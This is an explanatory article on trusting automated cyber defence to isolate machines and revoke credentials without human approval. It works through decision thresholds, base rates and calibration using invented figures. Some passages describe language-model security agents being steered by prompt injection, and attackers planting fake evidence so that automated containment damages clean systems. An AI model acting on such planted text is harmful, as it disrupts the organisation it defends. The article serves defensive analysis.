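# Trusting automated cyber defence to isolate machines and revoke credentials without prior human approval

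## What automated containment does, and what it means to trust it

Automated containment lets security software stop an attack from spreading without waiting for a person to agree. Its two main forms are host isolation, which cuts a computer off from the network, and credential revocation, which makes an account, password, key or login session unusable. People took both actions by hand long before software did. The work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Software can now act within seconds of the first sign of an attack. It can also make a wrongful containment just as quickly, locking out a machine or an account that no attacker had touched.

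### From alert to containment

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that starts mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows utility that Microsoft says attackers commonly abuse. The utility contacts an unfamiliar web address and downloads more code. Monitoring software on the employee's laptop records this activity and raises an alert. The alert alone does not prove an attack, because legitimate programs also use mshta.exe. An analyst therefore looks at what ran before and after, compares the address with lists of known attacker infrastructure, and searches for the same pattern on other machines.

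An analyst who thinks a laptop is under attack still has to ask what it is used for. *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells responders to establish a machine's type, its function and its owner's role before isolating it, because cutting off a critical machine may disrupt the business. A person therefore normally makes two judgements, one about the evidence and one about the harm that acting on it could do. An approval gate requires that person to agree before the action runs. Without the gate, either somebody has to make both judgements in advance or the software has to make them on the spot. CISA accepts that teams may configure automatic isolation where circumstances "warrant immediate containment", and leaves them to decide which circumstances do.

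### What isolation cuts and what it leaves open

An isolated computer stays switched on. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes a version in which the machine loses network access but stays connected to the vendor's security service, so analysts can keep monitoring it and release it later. Administrators can choose a selective version that also keeps Outlook and Teams working. Isolation stops an intruder from sending commands, copying data out or moving to other machines. It does not stop code that is already running, and CISA warns that automated steps that need no live contact with the attacker may still occur. For example, a program that has begun encrypting the local disk can finish without the network.

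The number of users, machines or services an action disrupts, called its blast radius, depends on details that an alert may not show. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, software that hosts many virtual computers on one physical machine, also cuts off all of those virtual computers from the network. An isolated laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN loses contact even with the security service. Machines behind a web proxy may fail to recover from isolation. Microsoft lets operators release a machine at any time. It also supplies a script that forces the release of machines that stop responding, but only on Windows.

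Isolation also requires the vendor's software on the suspect machine. If the software is missing, Microsoft's "contain device" action makes every protected computer block traffic to and from that machine. The instruction can take up to five minutes to reach them all, and computers without the software can still communicate with the suspect machine. For servers that the whole network depends on, such as those that handle sign-ins, Microsoft's automatic response blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic.

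### Taking away an account

The mildest form of revocation ends a session. When someone signs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues an access token, which gives access to the application, and a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. An administrator who revokes the refresh token stops the renewals, but the current access token keeps working until it expires, by default after an hour, according to Microsoft. Many browser applications also issue their own session tokens, which Microsoft's cloud identity service, Entra ID, cannot directly revoke. Some applications support continuous access evaluation, a newer mechanism that cuts access in near real time. After a session ends, the legitimate user can sign in again, but so can an attacker who knows the password.

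Resetting the password deals with that attacker, but it does not close sessions already open in applications. Microsoft advises resetting a compromised account's password twice on networks that use Active Directory, its older on-premises directory. It advises this because an intruder may hold the stored hash of the password, which works in place of the password, and because slow copying between servers can prolong the danger.

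Disabling an account goes further than forcing a new login, because the user cannot get new tokens for any application tied to the identity system. Tokens already issued still work until they expire. Disabling the account disrupts an innocent owner's work much more than a new login would, because most of the working day now depends on one account.

Microsoft's "contain user" action is a narrower option. It leaves the account active in the identity system, but protected machines reject its network logons and file-sharing traffic and end its remote sessions. Whoever controls the account can still use it to reach cloud services that do not depend on those machines. Microsoft lifts the block automatically within five days. Only Microsoft's automatic response can start the action, and an administrator needs one of the most privileged roles in the system to undo it.

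At the extreme, an organisation can revoke everyone's credentials. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) gives a single command that forces every user to sign in again. A heavier measure is to reset the password of KRBTGT, the account that signs every ticket issued by Kerberos, a Windows domain's authentication protocol. An intruder who steals that password can forge a ticket to anything in the domain, and Microsoft recommends resetting it twice to invalidate the forgeries. Rapid resets are contentious. FRSecure, a security consultancy, warns in its *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* that two resets in quick succession invalidate every existing ticket, force application servers to restart and risk destroying forensic evidence, and it advises against them under any circumstances. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls mass, rapid password resets the most important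 and most difficult part of expelling an intruder, partly because automated services can break when their passwords change.

Revoking credentials can require one user to type a password again or a company to restart its servers, so a good record of ending single sessions is weak evidence that software should be allowed to reset a domain.

### Who, or what, decides

The simplest automation is a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that the customer sets up beforehand. In Alert Logic's *Configure Simple Response for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, an administrator sets one up by listing the machines to exempt, picking the response, connecting the accounts and choosing when to respond. The inputs to the isolation playbook in Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* are a machine's identifier, name or address and the type of isolation, which is full by default. None of these inputs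 concerns the strength of the evidence. Anyone can read the rule, but whoever connected the playbook to a trigger decided how strong the evidence had to be, perhaps months earlier and with other cases in mind.

In vendor-run response, the security company writes the detection logic and sets the threshold for acting, as Microsoft does in its attack disruption service. The customer can exempt machines and reverse actions, but the decision to act depends on models that the vendor trains and updates.

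An agent built on a large language model reads the alert and the logs as text, chooses a query, reads the result, and continues until it reaches a verdict. If it has permission, it can then call the isolation command in the same way as it called the queries. Because nobody has written these steps in advance, the agent can handle cases that no playbook covers, but its behaviour is also harder to predict. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker steers the model by planting text in material it reads.

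Product announcements do not always make clear which kind of automation is on sale. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* reports the security firm Blackpoint's claim that its agent contains hijacked accounts in under two minutes on average. The announcement says the agent's training data include years of analysts' decisions, but it does not specify the type of model. A single system can also mix the approaches. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, described a design for software that plans its own responses to an intrusion. The design grew out of a NATO research project. Kott acknowledged that the software may have to fall back on simple condition-action rules when time runs short.

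Whichever kind of automation takes the action, a person can be involved in three ways, and a vendor that advertises human oversight may mean any of them. Requiring approval before the action can prevent a wrongful containment altogether, but it adds delay. Under supervision, the software acts at once while someone watches and can reverse the action. Mistakes still happen, but they may not last long if someone is actually watching and the reversal works. In a review, a person reads the record of what the software did after the event. This is too late to help an employee who has lost a morning's work, but the reviewer can correct the rule and see how often such mistakes occur.

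### Why approval is giving way

The usual argument for removing prior human approval is speed, and most of the figures come from companies that sell faster response. CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and movement onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company calls this average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. An analyst has less than the full breakout time to respond, because it is measured from the intrusion rather than the alert.

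Intruders who hold the right account can steal data without moving to a second machine, so breakout time doesn't measure these attacks. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), covering the year to June 2026, describes a criminal group that talked its way into single sign-on accounts by telephone and in one case went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. The relevant action against such attacks is to revoke credentials, and an access token that lasts an hour is still valid after a theft this fast is over.

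*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between a first intrusion and its hand-off to a second criminal group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The figure is so small because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so it doesn't measure how long defenders have to save the network. Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and in one documented case roughly 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything interactive, enough time for a competent analyst to have approved an isolation.

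Mandiant's data also include slow attacks. The median time that intruders went undetected rose to 14 days in 2025, and for espionage it was 122 days. A ten-minute human check adds almost nothing to a delay that long. The figures support dropping human approval for fast criminal attacks where the alert comes early, but give much less reason to drop it elsewhere. Automation can also be too slow, since a system that takes two minutes to act is too late for a 27-second breakout.

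Kott gives reasons other than speed for automating the response, pointing to the shortage of human experts and to malware that cuts or falsifies the link between a machine and the remote centre defending it, in which case there may be nobody to ask. He also recognises that an agent able to act can harm the computers it defends, and that this risk has to be weighed against the losses from doing nothing.

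### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Whether software should act alone depends partly on how often it is right, which can mean several things. The invented counts below describe a detector that examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real compromises.

| | Real compromise | No compromise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "compromised" | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Verdict "clean" | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
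| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. The 99 errors in the top row are false positives, and if the software isolates a machine on every positive verdict, each one is a wrongful containment. The detector still gives the correct verdict in 98.9% of all cases, so high overall accuracy does not mean that most of its positive verdicts are right.

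Precision is low because the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real compromises, is 1%. The detector raises a false alarm on only 1% of benign cases, but there are 99 benign cases for every real compromise. At a base rate of 10%, the same detector would have 91% precision. To reach 99% precision at the original base rate with the same recall, it could raise only about one false alarm among the 9,900 benign cases.

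Real base rates at the first stage of screening may be far lower than 1%. CrowdStrike reports that its threat hunters' systems produce more than 14 million leads a day and that the team sends customers some 36,000 notifications a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads. This ratio is only a rough guide, since one intrusion can generate many leads, but it shows how much filtering is needed before any automatic action could be tolerable.

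Precision alone can also make a system look better than it is. A detector that acts only on the most blatant case of the year, and gets it right, has a precision of 100% even though it missed every other case.

### Two senses of calibration

A detector may attach a confidence to each verdict, such as 90%. That confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 180 of 200 verdicts given at 90% are correct. Calibration differs from precision, though vendors sometimes use one word for both. Microsoft defines "confidence" in its automatic response as the precision of its detectors, which is measured over many cases and is not the probability that a particular machine is compromised. Calibration alone does not make a detector useful, because one that gave every case in the table a 1% chance of compromise would be perfectly calibrated but would never find an attack.

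Trust can also mean a person's attitude towards a system. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define it as the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See recommend aiming for appropriate reliance rather than as much trust as possible. They add that trust can be more or less specific. An analyst might sensibly trust a system to recognise ransomware on laptops but not on database servers, whereas a feeling that "the AI is good" is too general to help with either decision.

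Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, use the terms misuse and disuse for the resulting errors in behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, for instance by approving isolations without reading the evidence. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. After a few wrongful containments, an SOC may switch the feature off and lose its protection.

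A detector's confidence can be poorly calibrated while its operators' trust in it is well calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a detector assigns 99% confidence to its verdicts but is right 80% of the time. Its operators' reliance is still sound if they have learned this from their own records and check its verdicts accordingly. In the reverse case, a detector's 60% confidence is accurate, but a tired analyst approves everything it proposes.

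When software can isolate machines and revoke credentials without prior approval, the decision to rely on it moves from an analyst judging one case to whoever sets in advance which actions it may take and on which machines. That person may never see the software's verdicts on individual cases, and so needs some other basis for the decision.

There are several kinds of grounds for trusting automated containment. Decision theory can derive how sure a system must be before an action is worth taking, once someone has quantified the harms. Controlled tests can compare an agent's verdicts with known correct answers, though usually on networks much tidier than real ones. Experiments and surveys show how people treat automated advice, but the participants do not have to justify a real shutdown to colleagues. Reports from deployed systems concern real attacks, but the vendor generally chooses which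 numbers to publish. Proposed designs and rules set out limits that an organisation could impose, but only testing and use can establish whether those limits hold.

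## Theory: how much evidence an action needs

Fairly weak evidence may justify isolating a machine if a mistake would only lose one employee a morning's work, but it does not justify cutting off the server that takes a company's payments. Proportionality is the fit between how drastic an action is, how strong the evidence is and how much harm delay would do. Decision theory offers a way to calculate this fit.

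### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a detector has flagged a machine. The software can isolate it now or leave it connected until an analyst has looked at the case. Let p be the probability that an attacker has compromised the machine. Let B be the harm that isolating it now would prevent, compared with waiting for the analyst, and let C be the cost of isolating it if it is clean. Acting now gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is better on average when

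pB > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + C) > C. The software should therefore act alone when p is above C / (B + C).

B covers only the damage that isolation would prevent while the case waits, because the analyst would usually contain a real attack in the end. Isolation can't stop a program that is already encrypting files on the laptop's own disk, so those files don't count towards B. C covers the lost work and the effort of investigating and releasing the machine. The calculation assumes that the analyst will reach the right answer. If analysts make mistakes too, waiting is worth less and the threshold falls.

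The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. It is 1% if B is 99 times C, 50% if they are equal, and 80% if C is four times B.

Doctors face the same problem when they must decide on treatment before the diagnosis is certain. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer first described a "therapeutic threshold" in 1975. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the formula above with H in place of C. In the examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

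### Three invented cases

The amounts in this table are invented, and in dollars.

| Action | Cost if wrongful (C) | Harm prevented by acting now (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | 500 | 50,000 | about 1% |
| Isolate a payment server | 400,000 | 200,000 | about 67% |
| Revoke everyone's credentials | 5 million | 1 million | about 83% |

The laptop's owner has gone home and no analyst will see the alert for hours. In that time, an intruder could spread from the laptop to shared files. The payment server has an on-call team, so acting at once prevents less of the possible damage, and an outage stops sales immediately. In the last case, B is only 1 million because analysts could revoke the few accounts that look stolen while they decide about the rest.

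Many products let the customer choose one confidence level for every action, but no single level suits both isolating a laptop and revoking everyone's credentials. If a company sets the level at 90%, a laptop with a 50% chance of compromise stays connected, although isolating it would gain 24,750 on average (half of 50,000, less half of 500). If the company lowers the level to 50% to fix this, the software will revoke everyone's credentials when p is 60%, which loses 1.4 million on average.

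A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) suggests that raising a single confidence level may also achieve little. The simulation used a language model's verdicts on a two-day run with 73 attack cases. When the software isolated everything the model called malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, it took 16 actions a day, two of them wrongful. Wrongful actions included isolating an engineer who was working on an incident. At 0.95 it took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. The stricter level therefore prevented 0.7 wrongful actions a day, but also prevented 1.3 correct ones. About 9% of the actions at the stricter level were still wrongful, although a confidence of 0.95 implies at most 5%. A detector's stated confidence therefore cannot simply be used as p.

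In the same simulation, people who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time to contain of 28.7 minutes. The automatic policy at 0.8 contained only 17, with a median of 8.9 minutes. The software missed attacks partly because a "benign" verdict closed the alert, so nobody looked at it again. The threshold rule doesn't support closing these alerts, because when p is below the threshold, the better choice is to wait for a person to review the alert.

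### How fast a person can respond

The threshold depends on staffing as well as on the machine. If an analyst can review a daytime laptop alert within ten minutes, B might fall from 50,000 to 1,000, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 33%. If faster review cut the payment server's B from 200,000 to 50,000, its threshold would rise from 67% to 89%. A company might therefore give its software more authority at night than during working hours.

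A fast analyst will also release a wrongly isolated machine sooner, which lowers C. If B and C fall in the same proportion, the threshold does not change. It rises when much of C is incurred immediately, as when isolating a payment server cuts off transactions in progress.

Kott plans for the case where malware has cut a machine off from its defenders, so B is close to the whole damage and the threshold is low. He doubts that a person could usefully step in even over a working link, and compares this to a passenger grabbing the controls of a self-driving car just as a pedestrian appears. He would have people set the agent's goals and constraints beforehand and adjust them after watching it work. In the terms used here, people would set B and C and leave p to the software. This seems right for a car at speed but is less convincing for an office network, where an intrusion can leave the defenders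 an hour or more to respond.

### Milder actions

So far the software has had only two options, to isolate or to wait. Suppose the payment server has a 50% chance of compromise. Full isolation gains 100,000 and loses 200,000 on average, a net loss of 100,000. The software could instead block the server's connections to everything except the bank that processes its payments. This stops less of an attack, so B is 120,000, but most sales continue, so C is only 20,000. The restriction gains 60,000 and loses 10,000 on average, a net gain of 50,000, and its threshold is about 14%.

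Having a milder option also raises the probability of compromise needed to justify full isolation. Moving from the restriction to full isolation prevents a further 80,000 of harm if the server is compromised, and costs a further 380,000 if it is clean. By the same formula, the extra step is worth taking only above 83%. Between 67% and 83%, full isolation is better than doing nothing but worse than the restriction, so a company that compares each action only with doing nothing will isolate the server too readily.

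Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks, in a webcast reported by SC Media, recommended measures of this kind: reducing a user's privileges, asking for extra proof of identity, or putting a machine into a controlled "risk state" while analysts investigate. His company sells software that does this, and he gave no figures for how much of an attack these measures stop.

The benefit depends on how much less the milder measure costs. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) scored restricting a host's external connections at half the cost of shutting the host down. An outside party had rated the importance of each host's availability from 1 to 5, but the researchers chose the one-half ratio as a working assumption. If restricting the payment server cost half as much as isolating it, C would be 200,000 and the restriction would lose 40,000 on average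 when p is 50%. Some designs score actions by how easily people can undo them, which is a rough substitute for estimating C.

### Waiting for more evidence

The software can also look for more evidence before it acts. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to stop observing and act.

Suppose the payment server again has a p of 50%, and a second signal is available that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the server is compromised. Waiting for the signal reduces B by 10,000, and the software isolates the server only if the signal points to a compromise. There is a 45% chance that the server is compromised and the signal confirms it, which gains 190,000 and adds 85,500 to the average. There is a 5% chance that the server is clean and the signal is wrong, which loses 400,000 and subtracts 20,000 from the average. Otherwise the software leaves the server for the analyst, with no gain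 or loss. Waiting therefore gains 65,500 on average, compared with a loss of 100,000 for isolating at once and a gain of 50,000 for the restriction. Waiting is better than the restriction as long as the delay reduces B by less than about 44,000.

It is usually better to take actions that do little harm when mistaken without waiting for more evidence. Waiting for the signal before applying the restriction would reduce its value from 50,000 to 48,500. The signal is useless for the laptop because even a result suggesting that the machine is clean only lowers p from 50% to 10%, still far above the 1% threshold. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medicine, saying that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does.

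The 90% figure has to hold for machines that the first detector has already flagged, so the two signals must not be wrong in the same cases. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal to adapt safety limits from self-driving cars to cyber defence, describes an agent that isolates a critical server because it mistakes bulk file renaming, part of an approved migration, for ransomware. The proposal would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. Counts of renamed files and disk writes would not qualify as independent, because the migration raises both.

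In real monitoring, evidence keeps arriving, and the software must repeatedly decide whether to act or keep watching. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models a defender who sees only counts of alerts and login attempts, and uses them to update the estimated probability that an intrusion is under way. The defender can take up to three actions, in a fixed order: revoke all user certificates, block addresses that have triggered alerts, and block all incoming traffic. The paper proves that, if higher counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, the best policy is to take each action once the probability passes that action's threshold. The thresholds never fall from one action to the next, so the last action, which also cuts off every legitimate user, needs at least as much evidence as any other.

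They then trained policies of this kind in simulation and tested them on an emulated network of 31 components. In simulation, their method outperformed a standard one with a single threshold of 0.75. The learned policies performed almost as well as an ideal defender who knew exactly when the intrusion began, but they did less well against attackers who set off fewer alerts, and were more likely to act before those intrusions had started. Attacks were also much more common than on most real networks, with an intrusion beginning after an average of 100 steps (about 50 minutes at 30 seconds a step), and the attacker followed a fixed script.

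Ransomware adds a difficulty because B falls as p rises. The evidence grows stronger as the program encrypts more files, which leaves less to save. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes cases where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent from cases where they are not. Ransomware is a case where they are not, so a threshold calculated from B at the start of an attack will be too low later on. It may still be right to act early, on weaker evidence, while there are files left to save.

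### Costs that nobody has measured

One objection is that B and C are guesses. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002), an early attempt to include costs in automated response, faced this problem. It scored each type of attack for the damage it does and the cost of responding. An intruder who remotely gains full control of a machine scores 100 for damage and 60 for response, so the system responds. A quick scan for open ports scores 2 for damage and 5 for response, so the system only logs it. On traffic from a simulated military network, this rule cut the total cost by about 9% compared with responding to every detected attack.

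The rule leaves out p. That did little harm in the experiment, because the detectors were wrong on fewer than 0.2% of the test events, but it would matter a great deal for a detector like the one in the earlier example, whose positive verdicts were wrong about half the time. The rule can also treat a firewall and a workstation alike. Lee and colleagues multiply the damage score by the target's importance, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall, but they suggest multiplying the response score by the same number, which cancels out when the system compares the two scores. They also add a penalty for false alarms, which could be as large as the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, but it only counts towards the system's total cost and doesn't affect whether the system responds.

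Lee and colleagues warn that attempts to quantify every factor usually produce misleading results, because some factors cannot be expressed as money or probabilities. They recommend estimating relative sizes instead. The threshold rule can use such estimates because it needs only the ratio of B to C, but a poor estimate of that ratio still gives a poor threshold.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) takes its figures from the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. It describes software that isolates the network when the expected loss from leaving it connected exceeds the cost of containment. The paper puts the cost of containment at 15 million dollars, the expected loss at 92.58 million and the attacker's chance of success at 0.739. Dividing 15 by the product of the other two gives a threshold of about 22% for the probability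 that the attack is real. This calculation counts the cost of containment whether or not the attack is real, so it divides C by the whole loss. It agrees with C / (B + C) if B is the loss minus the cost of containment.

The inputs are harder to defend than the formula. Hossain and Calboreanu attribute MGM's losses of over 100 million dollars to the company's decision to shut down its systems by hand. They can fairly count those losses as harm that earlier action might have avoided, but the losses also suggest that wrongly cutting off the same systems could cost far more than 15 million dollars, the same as their estimate of the ransom Caesars paid. If a wrongful shutdown cost as much as the harm that a correct one prevented, the threshold would be 50%.

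The penalties assigned to mistakes also affect software that learns its own policy. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) trained containment policies under different penalties. The setting least tolerant of false positives had the highest regret, meaning it fell furthest short of a perfect policy, and its results varied widely between test periods. More balanced settings gave steadier policies. In medicine, too, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on how to determine the therapeutic threshold, and that the threshold varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh each risk.

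Wrong cost estimates matter more for some actions than for others. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs 5,000 instead of the estimated 500, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%, and a laptop with a 90% chance of compromise is still well above it. For the payment server, halving B raises the threshold to 80% and doubling it lowers the threshold to 50%, so at a p of 70% the decision to act depends on the estimate of B. It is sensible to automate an action only where p would exceed the threshold under any plausible estimate of the costs.

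### Who pays, and how often

The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. If the software isolates laptops at a p of 1%, it cuts off 99 employees with clean machines for every real compromise. The company still comes out slightly ahead, because 99 wrongful isolations at 500 each cost 49,500 and the one correct isolation saves 50,000. The employees who lost a morning's work may not think that gain justifies the disruption, especially if the same people are cut off repeatedly because their jobs involve unusual software. C may also rise above 500 if 99 complaints for every success lead the SOC to switch the feature off. An organisation can limit how many wrongful isolations any group bears, but it will then miss some attacks that the threshold alone would have caught.

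A more serious problem is many small errors with a single cause. Suppose the software flags 2,000 laptops at once, each with a p of 95%. If the errors are independent, about 100 of the isolations will be wrongful. But if all the alerts come from one new detection rule, there may be a 95% chance that the rule has found a real outbreak and a 5% chance that it is faulty and all 2,000 laptops are clean. The expected number of wrongful isolations is still 100, but the possible damage is much greater. At 500 each, 2,000 would cost 1 million, and the real cost would be higher because the help desk could not release so many machines quickly and the company might stop working. It could approach the 5 million in the table for revoking everyone's credentials.

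A rule applied to each laptop separately will never account for this. The organisation has to treat the whole batch as one action, with its own B, C and threshold. In a real outbreak B would be large too, so the right action might still be to isolate all 2,000, or it might be to isolate the first 50 and ask a person about the rest.

### Attackers who shape the evidence

Unlike a patient's disease, an intruder can learn how a company's software responds and change tactics. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) extended their earlier model to an attacker who adapts to the defence. The attacker chooses when to start and when to give up, and can see everything that the defender sees. Fixed defences, including the widely used intrusion prevention system Snort, did worse as the attacker learned, while a defence that trained against the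 changing attacker improved.

The defender's expected result was worst when its belief in an intrusion was about 25%. Hammar and Stadler explain that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but does not want the defender to become suspicious enough to use all its defences before the attack begins. The resulting strategies were partly random. The defender's chance of acting rose with its belief instead of jumping from never to always at a fixed threshold, which makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below the threshold. A company might struggle to explain to an employee that the software isolated their laptop partly by chance. The attacker in the model also has more information than most real intruders, and for safety reasons Hammar and Stadler did not test the strategies on a live network.

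An attacker can also exploit the defence by planting convincing signs of compromise on the payment server, making the software cause 400,000 of damage without breaking into anything that matters. The threshold offers little protection, because the planted evidence raises the software's estimate of p while the true probability of a serious compromise stays low. Lee and colleagues describe a related tactic, in which the attacker floods a detection system with malicious traffic until it can no longer keep track of every intrusion. They add that a response team with too many reports may have to raise its thresholds and so ignore real attacks. The organisation should rely less on evidence that outsiders can easily produce, however accurate the detector was in tests where no attacker tried to fool it.

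### The legal test of proportionality

Courts use proportionality to judge whether a public authority has gone too far in restricting people's rights. The test developed in German law, and European courts now apply versions of it. Once the authority has shown a legitimate aim, the court asks whether the measure can help achieve it (suitability) and whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well (necessity). It then weighs the burden on the people affected against the benefit. A company that isolates its own laptop does not normally have to pass this test, but the same questions fit its decision well.

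Suitability corresponds to B being above zero. Isolating an employee's laptop does nothing against an intruder who is using the employee's stolen session from another computer, so it fails this test however strong the evidence is. Necessity resembles the comparison with milder actions but is narrower, because a milder measure rules out an action only if it is equally effective. The restriction on the payment server prevents 120,000 of harm and full isolation prevents 200,000, so full isolation could count as necessary even at a p of 50%, where it loses money on average. A court would have to reject it when weighing burden against benefit.

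The weighing also differs from comparing pB with (1 − p)C, because a judge can decide that a burden is too heavy for the person who bears it, whatever everyone else gains. This handles the case of the 99 employees better than a sum does. But the legal test doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable, and software that acts within seconds needs a figure. An organisation could use the legal questions to rule out certain actions in advance, such as disconnecting machines on a hospital ward, and use thresholds for the rest.

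## Theory: whether the stated confidence can be believed

The threshold rule needs p, but detectors supply only a stated confidence, which was too high in the earlier simulation. To use this confidence as p, an organisation has to compare it with what investigators later found, which is difficult because real attacks are rare.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 cases, and attackers have compromised 10 of them, a base rate a hundred times lower than in the earlier table. The detector has 99% recall and flags 0.1% of clean cases, which is its false-positive rate. On average it catches 9.9 of the 10 compromises and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is about 9%. Perfect recall would barely change this. To reach 99% precision, the detector could raise only one false alarm per million cases, approximately.

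The same calculation in odds shows how much evidence each action needs. Before the verdict, the odds of a compromise are 1 to 9,999. A positive verdict multiplies them by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 990 here, and raises them to about 1 to 10. Isolating the laptop in the earlier example (threshold 1%) requires a multiplier of only about 100. Isolating the payment server (67%) requires about 20,000, and revoking everyone's credentials (83%) about 50,000. A positive verdict from this detector is therefore enough to justify isolating the laptop, but not either of the other two actions.

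Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one clean record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of plant control, in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in security.

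Filtering in stages helps. If a first filter keeps every attack and discards 99% of the clean cases, the odds that a remaining case is an attack rise to about 1 to 100. To reach 99% precision, a second check must then be 9,900 times as likely to flag an attack as a clean case. But it has to achieve that on the clean cases that the first filter failed to discard.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an analyst groups past cases by the probability the software gave them, then counts how many in each group were real compromises. The counts below are invented.

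| Stated probability | Cases | Compromised | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the 95% group lies below the diagonal and the 10% group lies above it. The detector is therefore overconfident in the 95% group.

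Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

(100 × 0.15 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.095

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a compromised machine and 0 for a clean one. In the top group, a compromised machine adds 0.05², or 0.0025, while a clean one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The average over all 200 cases is 0.188, and lower is better. A detector that gave every case 65%, the overall share of compromises, would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.228, because it would not separate compromised machines from clean ones.

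ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a different grouping can change which of two methods looks better. A worse problem for containment is that ECE can be low even when the detector is badly overconfident in the few cases that would trigger action. Suppose the detector that examined 100,000 cases gives its 110 positive verdicts a confidence of 99% and every other case almost 0%. Only 9% of the positive verdicts are right, a gap of 90 points, but they are so few that the ECE is about 0.001. A buyer who saw only that number would think the detector almost perfect. The buyer also needs the share of verdicts that were correct among the cases that would trigger the action.

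### Correcting the scores

Recalibration adjusts the detector's scores without changing the detector itself. In the table, the analyst could replace 95% with 80% and 10% with 20%, which lowers the Brier score to 0.175. When scores take many values, a common method called Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into a probability. The analyst should then test the correction on fresh cases, because it will look good on the cases used to fit it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) recommends recalibrating alert scores and warns that thresholds set on uncorrected scores may not match the actual risk.

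Recalibration needs past cases with known answers. Analysts usually investigate the machines that the software isolated, but they may never look again at those it cleared, so some of the "clean" labels will be wrong. The past cases must also contain the same proportion of attacks as the live network. Suppose half the cases in a laboratory test set are attacks, and "attack" verdicts given with 99% confidence are right 99 times in 100. On a network where one case in 10,000 is a compromise, the same score means a probability of compromise of about 1%, even if the attacks and the clean cases each look exactly as they did in the laboratory.

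### Language-model agents judging their own work

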